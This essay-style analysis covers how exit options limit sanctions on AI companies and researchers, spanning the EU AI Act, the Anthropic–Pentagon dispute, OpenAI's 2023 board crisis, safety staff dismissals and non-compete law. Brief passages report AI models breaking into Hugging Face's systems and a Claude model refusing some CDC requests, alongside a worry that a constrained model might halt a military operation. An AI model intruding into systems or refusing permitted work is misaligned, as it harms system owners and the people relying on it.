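If a company is free to leave, the EU's leverage over its future conduct is limited to what the EU market is worth to that company. Suppose a developer has worldwide turnover of €40 billion and earns €3 billion a year in profit from the EU. The largest possible fine is €1.2 billion, so the developer would rather pay it than leave. An order to withdraw its models is a stronger threat because it could cost the developer the full €3 billion every year. But if complying with the Act cost €4 billion a year, the developer would do better to leave the EU market. The American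 government, by contrast, may be able to threaten most of the company's value.

Smaller developers may have little to lose by leaving Europe. The €15 million ceiling applies to any company with turnover below €500 million, so one with turnover of €20 million could be fined nine months' revenue. If it makes only a small profit in the EU, it may choose to sell elsewhere, especially if it has no European assets to seize.

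A company might also try to keep a powerful model for its own use and sell nothing based on it in the EU. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover even models that companies never release publicly. The question became more pressing after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI later reported that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in.

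### Products withheld from Europe

Several companies have kept products out of the EU without leaving it. In July 2024, Meta said it would delay its most powerful generative models there because of what it called unpredictable regulation (AFP, *Meta will delay latest AI in EU over 'unpredictable' regulation*, 2024). Google launched AI Overviews, which puts AI-written answers above search results, in the US in May 2024 but initially held it back from Europe. According to the think tank CEPA, the companies said they were being cautious because of several new laws, while many European policymakers suspected them of delaying launches to undermine those laws.

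In June 2026, Apple announced that its new assistant, Siri AI, would not launch on iPhones and iPads in the EU that year, although Mac users there would get it. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to give rivals equal access. Apple said the European Commission's reading of the law would force it to let any AI assistant read private data and control other apps without adequate protection. It had proposed an intermediary program to make such access safer and wanted 18 months to phase it in.

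The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, gave a different account in *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026). He said nothing in the law stopped Apple from launching the product and that the company had merely asked for an 18-month exemption. Granting it would have left Siri AI as the only assistant with a fair chance of being chosen by iPhone users. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, discussed the matter with the EU's technology commissioner on 30 June, but the product stayed off European iPhones. By October the earliest likely date was spring 2027, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Siri AI* (Aymeric, 2026), and Apple had deliberately used the absence to put pressure on Brussels.

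Both accounts may be partly true, since a company can have real security concerns and also hope that disappointed customers will complain to their governments. Apple showed that it could do without one feature in Europe for a while, but it kept selling iPhones there throughout the dispute. Giving up the market would be much harder. The Commission kept the rule but did not get the product it wanted opened to competition.

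Four of the largest AI developers usually release their models in the EU and UK as soon as in the US. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the US, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rate in the EU, at about 26%. Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which ranked as the most capable model at the time, although software developers could use it at once. In the first five months of 2026, the companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model.

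The report tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases it identified mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the main obstacle, particularly where companies had trained models on personal data. The report found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of the delays or non-releases, but the period it covered ended before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The number of delays fell, perhaps because companies found Europe too valuable to neglect or because regulators had clarified the data protection rules. Neither explanation shows how a company would respond to an order that made its best model much more expensive to offer.

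Withholding a product does not always keep Europeans from using it. Fortune (2025) reported a growing number of online guides to reaching blocked tools, such as OpenAI's video generator Sora, through a VPN, a service that makes a user appear to be in another country. Someone in Paris can get an American internet address in a few minutes, whereas Bradford's theory treats consumers as unable to move. If many people use VPNs this way, a company loses fewer European users by withholding its product, and the EU has less leverage over it.

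## The view that exit protects people and firms from bad overseers

Some penalties are undeserved, though both views so far treat exit mainly as a way to avoid deserved ones. Suppose Ruth's board had fired her for insisting on the safety tests instead of for skipping them. With the same figures as before, the rival's offer would limit her loss to $70,000, and few people would want her to lose more. At least one of the safety researchers OpenAI has dismissed disputes the company's reasons.

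The cap on a penalty also limits what a spiteful or careless overseer can take. People who hold the third view therefore want W to stay high and c to stay low. Montesquieu thought that movable wealth made rulers govern more wisely.

### Tiebout's towns

The economist Charles Tiebout gave this idea its best-known form in "A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures" (1956). Economists at the time doubted that anything like a market could decide how much a government should spend on parks or police, because anyone asked what a park is worth to them has a reason to understate it and let others pay. Tiebout answered that people reveal what they want from local government by moving. A family that values good schools picks a town with good schools and high taxes, while a couple without children picks a cheaper one.

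The option to move also limits how much a town can overcharge. Suppose one town charges each household $3,000 a year for services that its neighbour provides for $2,500, and moving costs the equivalent of $200 a year. A household that leaves saves $300 a year, net of moving costs. The first town can charge at most $200 more than its neighbour before it starts to lose people.

Tiebout needed strong assumptions to get this result:

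- People can move freely, and they go where the mix of taxes and services suits them best.
- They know how the towns differ.
- There are many towns to choose from.
- Jobs tie nobody down. Tiebout imagined everyone living on dividends.
- One town's services neither help nor harm people in another.
- Each town has a best size, and towns below it try to attract residents.

Supporters of regulatory competition apply the same reasoning to companies and rules. A government that takes two years to approve a harmless product loses developers to one that takes two months, and then has a reason to speed up. Variety also helps governments learn. Nobody yet knows which safety tests best predict harm from an AI model, and ten governments trying different tests may find out sooner than ten bound to the same one.

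The assumptions behind this view fit frontier AI badly. Few countries have enough chips to host a frontier developer, and moving is very expensive. Spillovers are a more basic problem, because the people harmed by an AI system may not live where its developer settles. Suppose a developer brings its host country 100 in jobs and taxes, and its model causes 150 of harm worldwide, of which 15 falls on the host's residents. The host gains 85 by accepting the developer without a safety rule, while the world loses 50. The foreigners who bear the other 135 have no vote in the host country. Moving won't protect them either if criminals can use the model to attack hospital computers anywhere.

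Tiebout's argument therefore works best for burdens that fall on the company and its customers, such as pointless paperwork or an official's grudge. It gives little support to a company that leaves to avoid a rule that protects third parties.

### What Anthropic refused

Supporters of exit can point to a dispute between Anthropic and the US government in early 2026, in which the company may have needed protection from its overseer. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

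That autumn, the department told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. Both limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or enforce the limits technically.

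Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, which would have let both sides end the arrangement. Instead, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree. If it refused, he would shut it out by designating it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created with sabotage by adversaries in mind. Alternatively, he might stop it from leaving by using the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

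### The penalties and the rulings

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, and the government announced the first penalties the next day.

| Measure | What it did | Rulings up to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump's directive | Told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months to phase them out | District court barred most of the agencies it sued from carrying it out |
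| Hegseth's order to contractors | Banned companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic | District court struck it down |
| Designation under a defence procurement law | Excluded Anthropic from supplying national security systems | District court struck it down |
| Designation under a 2018 supply chain law | Excluded Claude from the department's supply chain | Appeals court upheld it, 2–1 |

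A supplier that loses one customer can usually fall back on the others, but the order to contractors threatened that fallback. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, rent it computing power and also sell to the military. Read literally, the order would have made them choose between Anthropic and the military. A sanction binds when it lowers W at many venues at once, and the overseer using that method here may have been acting out of spite.

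Anthropic estimated that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. But on 26 March, within a month, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court, so nobody knows what they would have cost in full.

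On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She noted that Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential to national security only days before calling it a threat. On 4 March, after the formal designation, a senior official had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his powers, and she left the department free to choose another supplier.

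Anthropic had to challenge the designation under the 2018 law in a different court, the federal appeals court in Washington. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the judges declined to suspend the designation, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and the danger of judges managing military procurement during a conflict. The court upheld the designation on 25 September in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation. The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down and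 cause a military operation to fail.

In the California case, nobody disputed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it. But a model can still refuse a task because of how its developer trained it. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem. Hegseth's worry therefore had some basis, but the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other models whose workings are opaque.

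On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic warned that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words described different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

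The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that the measures against Anthropic were retaliatory. In *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, Noble and McSherry (2026) write for the EFF that the administration's approach to AI safety is "haphazard at best" and at worst unconstitutional. The EFF and the libertarian Cato Institute also joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) in support of Anthropic. The EFF objects to how and why the government used its power, so someone can accept its argument and still want strict AI rules.

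### Invitations from Germany and Austria

Two European politicians proposed Europe as an alternative base for Anthropic. One of them, Matthias Mieves, digital policy spokesman for Germany's Social Democrats, wrote in March to Chancellor Friedrich Merz and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. DW's *AI* (2026) reports that he proposed a new base in a city such as Berlin, Paris or Munich, an alliance of European investors, including pension funds, and a guarantee that the Commission and leading European countries would work with the company.

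Daniel Abbou, the head of Germany's AI industry association, liked the idea but thought it unrealistic. Anthropic's main investors included Amazon and Google, and it depended on American cloud providers and capital markets, so moving might endanger its contracts and funding. He thought a European laboratory run jointly with Anthropic was more practical. Mieves admitted that the plan would probably fail and said he wanted Europe to think bigger.

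Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, made a similar appeal in June, after a US export order cut Europeans off from Anthropic's two most advanced models. He asked the Commission to explore the company's "strategic establishment and participation" in the EU and spoke of legal certainty, market access and capital. The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026) notes that he did not explain how this would work. He could have meant anything from a subsidiary to an equity stake. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* describes a move as unlikely because the company is patriotic and President Trump might retaliate.

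As reported, neither politician offered the computing power a frontier developer needs, or a way to get its chips and weights past American export controls. An invitation raises W only if the company could continue its work after accepting. Anthropic's real alternative was its other customers, most of whom it could serve without moving. A smaller company with little equipment might have found a European base more useful.

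### Choosing a regulator, but not choosing none

Companies might gain some of the benefits of exit without leaving a country. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments require companies to buy regulation from government-licensed private firms. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed AI rules, and that industry bodies lack the democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should bear.

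Under their proposal, the government first sets an outcome. It might be a number, such as the share of fraudulent transactions a bank's system may approve, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars. Private regulators then apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve the outcome. Each company must hire one of them, and the regulator can write rules, monitor compliance (for example, with software that automatically samples a bank's transactions) and penalise violations. The government audits the regulators to check that they still achieve the outcome.

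A company can therefore leave a slow or unfair regulator, but it must move to another one. Suppose one regulator charges a fee of 10 and requires paperwork that costs the company 30, while another charges 12, requires paperwork that costs 5, and achieves the same accident rate. The company saves 23 by switching, and the public is no worse off. Hadfield and Clark expect this competition to encourage better regulatory technology. A private regulator could also work in many countries, with a licence from each.

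The scheme separates useful exit from evasion only if the government can tell an efficient regulator from a lax one. An audit can do this quickly for frequent events such as fraud, but telling them apart may take decades when the harm is a rare disaster. If a lax regulator has five clients for four years, and each client has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year, there is about an 82% chance that nothing goes wrong and the regulator's record looks perfect. The government would have to inspect the regulator's methods as well as its results, which takes much of the technical skill the scheme is supposed to supply.

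Switching also needs limits. If a company could change regulators in the middle of an investigation, it could escape a deserved penalty just as Ruth did. An open case or unpaid fine would have to follow the company to its next regulator, just as a shared register makes a person's open cases and penalties follow them. A company could still move to a country with no such scheme, unless it needs a licensed regulator to sell in the markets it wants.

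Regulatory markets would not have helped Anthropic much in its dispute either. The penalties came from the government itself, and Judge Lin found that the ones she reviewed went beyond what a customer may do when choosing a supplier. A government that wanted to punish a company could also pressure the regulators it licenses.

### The innocent and the guilty use the same door

Easy exit weakens all sanctions, so it protects people who deserved theirs as well as people who didn't. A rival that hires Ruth may not know whether her board fired her for skipping the tests or for insisting on them, and if it only wants her skills, it may not care.

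A common reply is that appeals and due process (fair procedure, such as notice of the charge and a chance to answer it) can protect the innocent at less cost. Suppose boards dismiss 100 people like Ruth, 10 of them wrongly, and anyone who wins an appeal recovers everything. The table gives losses in thousands of dollars and excludes the cost of appeals.

| Arrangement | Loss to each person rightly dismissed | Total loss to the ten wrongly dismissed |
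|---|---|---|
| Rivals hire freely | 70 | 700 |
| Shared register, no appeals | 620 | 6,200 |
| Shared register, appeals clear eight of the ten | 620 | 1,240 |

Appeals keep the penalty for the guilty at 620 and remove most of the harm to the innocent. But the innocent still lose more than they would if rivals hired freely, unless appeals clear at least nine of the ten. An appeal panel that also clears many guilty people weakens the deterrent.

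Judge Lin's ruling gives this reply some support. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California weighed Anthropic's interests, the risk of error and the burden a fuller procedure would place on the government. It found that the department had misunderstood how Anthropic's technology works, and that the company could easily have corrected the mistake if anyone had asked. Sending a letter and waiting a few weeks would have been a small burden on the government.

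Giving advance notice of a sanction is riskier when the target can leave quickly. American courts let the government freeze a suspected terrorist group's money without warning because the group might otherwise move it. Similarly, a developer warned of an order to withhold its model could publish the weights the same day. Easy exit therefore gives overseers a reason to punish first and hold the hearing later, when a hearing does less to protect innocent targets.

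Appeals also depend on judges willing to overrule the overseer. Two courts considered closely related measures against Anthropic and disagreed about whether the government had retaliated. Seven months after Hegseth's announcement, the company had won against the broadest penalties but was still shut out of the military supply chain. It could afford lawyers, and former judges, retired officers and employees of rival companies filed briefs on its side. A junior researcher with a grievance against her employer would have much less help, so the offer of another job may protect her better than a right of appeal.

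The disagreement among the three views depends partly on facts. If a dismissal rarely harms a person's prospects with other employers, boards have little power over talented staff, but wrongly dismissed staff can recover easily. If companies seldom move when rules tighten, governments can regulate alone more safely than the first view implies, and exit protects companies less than the third view implies. If limits on model weights can remain in force after publication, a developer can't put its model beyond an overseer's reach just by releasing it. If chokepoints such as advanced chips last, a few governments will keep their power over the largest developers, whether they use it well or badly.

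## Whether AI labs can remove people whom rivals will hire

An AI company can dismiss almost anyone it employs, but it cannot choose who hires them afterwards. AI researchers need no licence, and no shared register tracks them from job to job, as one does in some licensed occupations. The best-documented attempt to remove someone from an AI lab is OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, which was reversed after five days. Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, later brought against the company.

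### Five days in November

OpenAI started as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the business that sold ChatGPT. The board could hire and fire the chief executive, and its duty was to the nonprofit's mission. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI* that the company had warned investors it had no obligation ever to make a profit. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

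The plan to remove Altman grew out of talks between three independent directors (Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) and Ilya Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* (October 2025), the three directors asked him for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo. It accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

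The four directors voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman, as Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9* (2026) reports. On Thursday 16 November they told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would take over the next day. They told Altman around noon on Friday, then announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from the board, and he resigned from the company within hours. GeekWire, which examined more than 200 court documents, found that Microsoft learned of the decision 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too.

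On Saturday evening Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, sent Altman a plan for a new subsidiary to support him. Microsoft's lawyers had the papers ready to file on Monday morning. The board let two resignation deadlines pass, on Saturday and Sunday, then replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman, with colleagues, would lead a new research team at Microsoft.

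By Monday 20 November, OpenAI employees had written to the board that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for the whole staff. They threatened to leave unless all the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. When thezvi compiled the events that day, 505 of about 770 employees had signed the letter, and the number was later claimed to be about 650. Sutskever also signed.

On Tuesday Scott publicly promised to match the pay of anyone who left OpenAI for Microsoft. Altman texted with Microsoft's executives throughout the day about who should sit on a new board. Nadella rejected one candidate, and Scott answered "Strong strong no" to another. Late that night OpenAI announced that Altman was coming back. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

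### What the job guarantee changed

Altman held no shares in OpenAI, so he stood to lose mainly his role, and with it the people he led and the technology they worked on. Microsoft already had plenty of computers and, through its investment deals, extensive rights to OpenAI's technology, but it still needed OpenAI's staff.

Suppose, using invented figures, that Altman's position was worth $1 million to him. A new lab at Microsoft would be worth $300,000 to him without his colleagues and $900,000 with most of them, and moving would cost him $20,000. Dismissal would then cost him $720,000 if he went alone but only $120,000 if most of them followed.

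Altman's colleagues faced a slightly different choice, because his dismissal had also made their own jobs less valuable. Suppose an employee's job was worth 1,000 before the crisis, much of it in profit shares, and 500 with Altman gone. An ordinary job elsewhere was worth 400, a Microsoft job with matching pay was worth 950, and moving cost 20.

| Best outside offer | Value of staying | Value of leaving | Is the threat to resign credible? |
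|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary job elsewhere | 500 | 380 | No |
| Microsoft job with matching pay | 500 | 930 | Yes |

An offer to Altman alone would have left most employees in the first row. Extending it to all of them made their threat to leave credible and raised W for Altman as well. The board's legal power did not change between Friday and Tuesday, but holding firm might have left it running a company with hardly any staff.

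Few employers could have made such an offer. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated that absorbing the team would cost roughly $25 billion, including unvested equity (shares or similar rights that employees had not yet earned). Siegler's *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI* traces the figure to texts from OpenAI's chief operating officer, who put the total at $29 billion including Sutskever's stake.

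In Clark and colleagues' game, a credible threat works only if the other side values what it would lose. OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return. Toner replied, in Sutskever's recollection, that this would be consistent with OpenAI's mission. If all four directors had felt that way, they might have let the staff go. Sutskever's answer at that point was "definitely" no. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Sutskever's testimony that he signed the letter to try to save the company.

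### Silence, shares and investors

The timing suggests that Microsoft's guarantee was not the only reason OpenAI's board gave in, although Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*, credits the guarantee with forcing it to. Before Nadella announced anything, several researchers had resigned on Friday, and the press had reported over the weekend that the board had agreed in principle to step down. Those talks stalled over who would replace the directors and whether they would clear Altman of wrongdoing. At least 505 employees had also signed the letter before Scott publicly promised to match their pay. But Altman already had options besides Microsoft. The investor Vinod Khosla had signalled that he might fund a new company, and Salesforce's chief executive offered to match the pay of any OpenAI employee who joined him.

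The board's silence also hurt it. The staff letter complained that the directors had never produced written evidence, and Nadella could not get clear answers from them either. At the trial in May 2026 he called the episode "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. Toner testified that the cause was a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than any one thing. Employees might have reacted differently if they had heard this at the time. But publication would also have exposed weaknesses in the evidence. Sutskever had taken most or all of his screenshots from Murati and had not checked some of her claims with the people involved. He later called the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

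Employees also had money at stake. They were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft swallows OpenAI's core team* estimated that key employees' holdings would be worth more than $10 million each. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, considered the sale almost certain to fail unless Altman returned. Many employees therefore had a reason to want Altman back even if they had never planned to work for Microsoft. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about his own equity that Saturday.

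Investors had similar reasons. Shontell understood that a venture capital firm had helped draft the staff letter. Nadella wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a rival company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, and he said in his deposition that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing". *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella denied demanding the reinstatement but acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft.

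The board's silence, the share sale and the investors' interests help explain why so many people wanted Altman back, but they explain less well why the board gave in so quickly. If angry employees had had nowhere comparable to go, they could have complained for months while the directors waited. The evidence cannot show whether a board with a well-prepared public case would have kept enough of its staff to survive the same job offers.

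### Dismissed and rehired on the same day

Murati later left OpenAI and founded an AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, with Barret Zoph as a co-founder and its chief technology officer. In January 2026 she dismissed Zoph, and OpenAI, his former employer, announced the same day that he was returning.

Thinking Machines had concerns about Zoph's conduct, but the allegation is disputed, and OpenAI said it did not share those concerns. OpenAI also said the hire had been under way for several weeks. If so, Zoph may already have preferred OpenAI's offer to his existing job, meaning that W − c was higher than V. In that case, a dismissal would have done him no harm beyond any damage to his reputation.

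A company in OpenAI's position is a poor judge of such an allegation because it wants the person's skills. The old employer isn't neutral either, since it may be angry about losing someone to a competitor. A quick rehiring therefore shows that the dismissal did not keep the person out of work, but it is little evidence of whether the dismissal was fair. Zoph left OpenAI about five months later, but senior people change AI companies often and for many reasons, so his departure does not show that the earlier dismissal caused it.

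### The dismissals of October 2026

The same ease of movement can protect an employee who has annoyed an employer by doing the right thing. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

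OpenAI and the employees it fired disagree about the reasons. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports Korbak's account that OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her the access for recruiting work and had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

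OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three fired safety researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals "were about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not publish the details, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

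If rivals offer the three similar work at similar pay, the dismissals will do them little harm, and OpenAI will be less able to frighten others. But some of what a safety researcher values may exist at only one company. No other lab can let Korbak audit OpenAI's models, even if it matches his salary. A rival may also hesitate to hire someone whose former employer has publicly accused them of mishandling confidential information. In that case, the accusation works as an informal blacklist with no appeal. In a joint letter, the three wrote that the way OpenAI had handled their dismissals was making current employees afraid to speak up.

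Others leave voluntarily. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, another member of OpenAI's safety team, resigned that autumn and published an essay criticising the company's level of care. The newsletter also carried AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's advice that people who prioritise safety should leave frontier companies. In Hirschman's terms, Robinson used exit to strengthen his voice. But if many people did the same, the companies would lose the employees most likely to object from within.

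### What makes leaving expensive

The most common tie is deferred pay, often in shares that employees earn over several years. It deters moves only until a rival offers to replace the unearned shares, as Microsoft did. A company can also abuse its position by threatening to take back pay that employees have already earned. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to cancel departing employees' earned shares if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI abandoned the terms after the news site Vox revealed them.

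Trade-secret law can make some moves to a rival ruinous. Anthony Levandowski left Google's self-driving car project in 2016 and soon joined Uber. Google's sister company Waymo sued Uber over files he had downloaded, and Uber fired him. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret, and an arbitration panel's award left him owing Google $179 million. xAI also sued an engineer, Xuechen Li, over files it said he had taken shortly after accepting a job at OpenAI, and in 2025 a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. Both cases involved files, and someone who leaves with only skills and general knowledge is much safer, particularly in California, where courts refuse to block a new job merely because the employee might use a former employer's secrets.

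Visas constrain some researchers much more than others. A foreign researcher in the United States on an H-1B, a common visa for skilled workers, usually has 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. A famous researcher may have offers within a day, but a junior one who needs three months to find work may have to leave the country. Governments can also stop people from leaving more directly, as China did when it barred the founders of the AI company Manus from travelling abroad.

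The need for computing power further limits where people can go, because anyone who wants to train frontier models needs an employer or investor with enormous resources. "If there is no funding, there is no big computer," Sutskever told the court in Musk's case. He left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded an AI company, Safe Superintelligence, something few of his former colleagues could have done.

### Non-compete clauses in California and Britain

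A non-compete clause bars an employee from working for a competitor for some time after leaving. California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, has refused to enforce such clauses against ordinary employees since 1872. Since 2024, they have also been void under state law regardless of where the employee signed them. Google DeepMind is based in London, and English courts will enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than reasonably necessary. British employers can also hold staff to notice periods of several months and pay them to stay at home, which is called garden leave. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind used paid non-competes of up to a year for some of its British staff.

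Suppose Ruth works in London, and a 12-month non-compete clause cuts the value of the rival's offer from $950,000 to $700,000 because the field changes quickly and some of her knowledge will be out of date by the time she can start. Dismissal now costs her $320,000 instead of $70,000. With a 50% chance of detection, her expected loss is $160,000, which is more than her $100,000 bonus for skipping the safety tests, so the threat of dismissal deters her.

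The non-compete clause would hurt her just as much if the board had fired her for insisting on the tests. English law offers limited protection. If an employer seriously breaches the employment contract when it dismisses someone, for instance by not giving the notice it owes, it generally can't enforce the non-compete. But a dismissal can be unfair without breaching the contract, in which case this rule doesn't apply. In 2023 the Conservative government proposed limiting non-competes to three months, but it left office without enacting the limit.

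Some of the best evidence on how non-competes affect movement between employers comes from Michigan. The state banned them until 1985, when a reform of competition law repealed the ban, apparently by accident. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), by Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming, used patent records to track when inventors started patenting for a different employer. It found that movement between employers in Michigan fell by about 8% relative to states that still did not enforce non-competes. The effect was larger for inventors with narrow specialities or skills tied to one firm. A later study by Natarajan Balasubramanian and colleagues found that after Hawaii banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015, their mobility rose by 11% and the pay of new hires by 4%.

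These effects are modest and mostly concern people who could have kept their jobs. Someone who has just been fired will look for work whatever their contract prohibits, so a non-compete may have little effect on whether they move but a large effect on how much they lose by moving. Patent records also miss inventors who stop patenting, and neither study covers people with offers as large as those in AI. Marx and Fleming, with Jasjit Singh, later found that Michigan's change had pushed inventors, especially the most productive ones, toward states that did not enforce non-competes. A British clause might likewise encourage ambitious researchers to start their careers in California.

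California's labs cannot easily solve this problem by agreeing not to hire people whom another lab has dismissed. In 2010 the US Justice Department took action against Apple, Google and several other technology companies for promising not to recruit one another's staff, and four of them later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by employees. A pact limited to people who had broken safety rules would have a better justification, but it would still be an agreement between competitors to restrict hiring. A legislature or licensing body would probably have to create the rule.

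## What happens to dismissed police officers, financial advisers and doctors

Lawmakers have created such rules for other occupations. When an American police officer, financial adviser or doctor loses a position over misconduct, the next employer can often look up the record, and an authority can bar the worst offenders from the work. Researchers have followed more than a million officers and advisers from job to job, which gives a rough measure of how much a dismissal harms a person's career when other employers can find out about it.

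### Fired police officers in Florida

The United States has over 15,000 law-enforcement agencies, and an officer who loses a job at one can apply to the others. Tim Loehmann left the police in Independence, Ohio, after his supervisors concluded that he could not make good decisions under stress. The Cleveland police hired him without reviewing his personnel file, and in 2014 he shot and killed Tamir Rice, a twelve-year-old boy.

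Two law professors, Grunwald and Rappaport, made the first systematic count of such moves in *The Wandering Officer* (2020). They used the employment records of about 98,000 full-time officers at almost 500 Florida agencies over roughly thirty years up to 2016. They treated officers as fired if an agency had dismissed them for misconduct or poor performance, or if they had resigned under investigation.

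In an average year, just under 1,100 officers fired by one agency were working for another, about 3% of all officers in the state. By 2016 the share was just over 2%. The true figures are probably higher, because the data don't include firings in other states or resignations that only looked voluntary.

That share depends on both how many officers agencies fire and how many of them find new work. Only 17% of officers fired from their last job found another full-time police job in Florida, compared with 39% of those who left with no firing on their record. The comparison is rough because some fired officers may not have looked for police work and some of the others had retired, but excluding everyone over fifty gave a similar result.

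| Officer's history | Found another police job after leaving | Later fired from the new job | Serious complaints per officer in the new job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never fired | 39% | 8.7% | 0.07 |
| Fired from last job | 17% | 18.4% | 0.13 |
| Fired from an earlier job | 43% | 14.7% | 0.12 |
| New recruit | – | 10.5% | 0.08 |

Fired officers who returned to policing took a median of 350 days to do so. The others took 17 days, often because they had lined up their next job before resigning. The fired officers also moved to agencies that were smaller, with 194 officers on average instead of 343, and spent less per officer.

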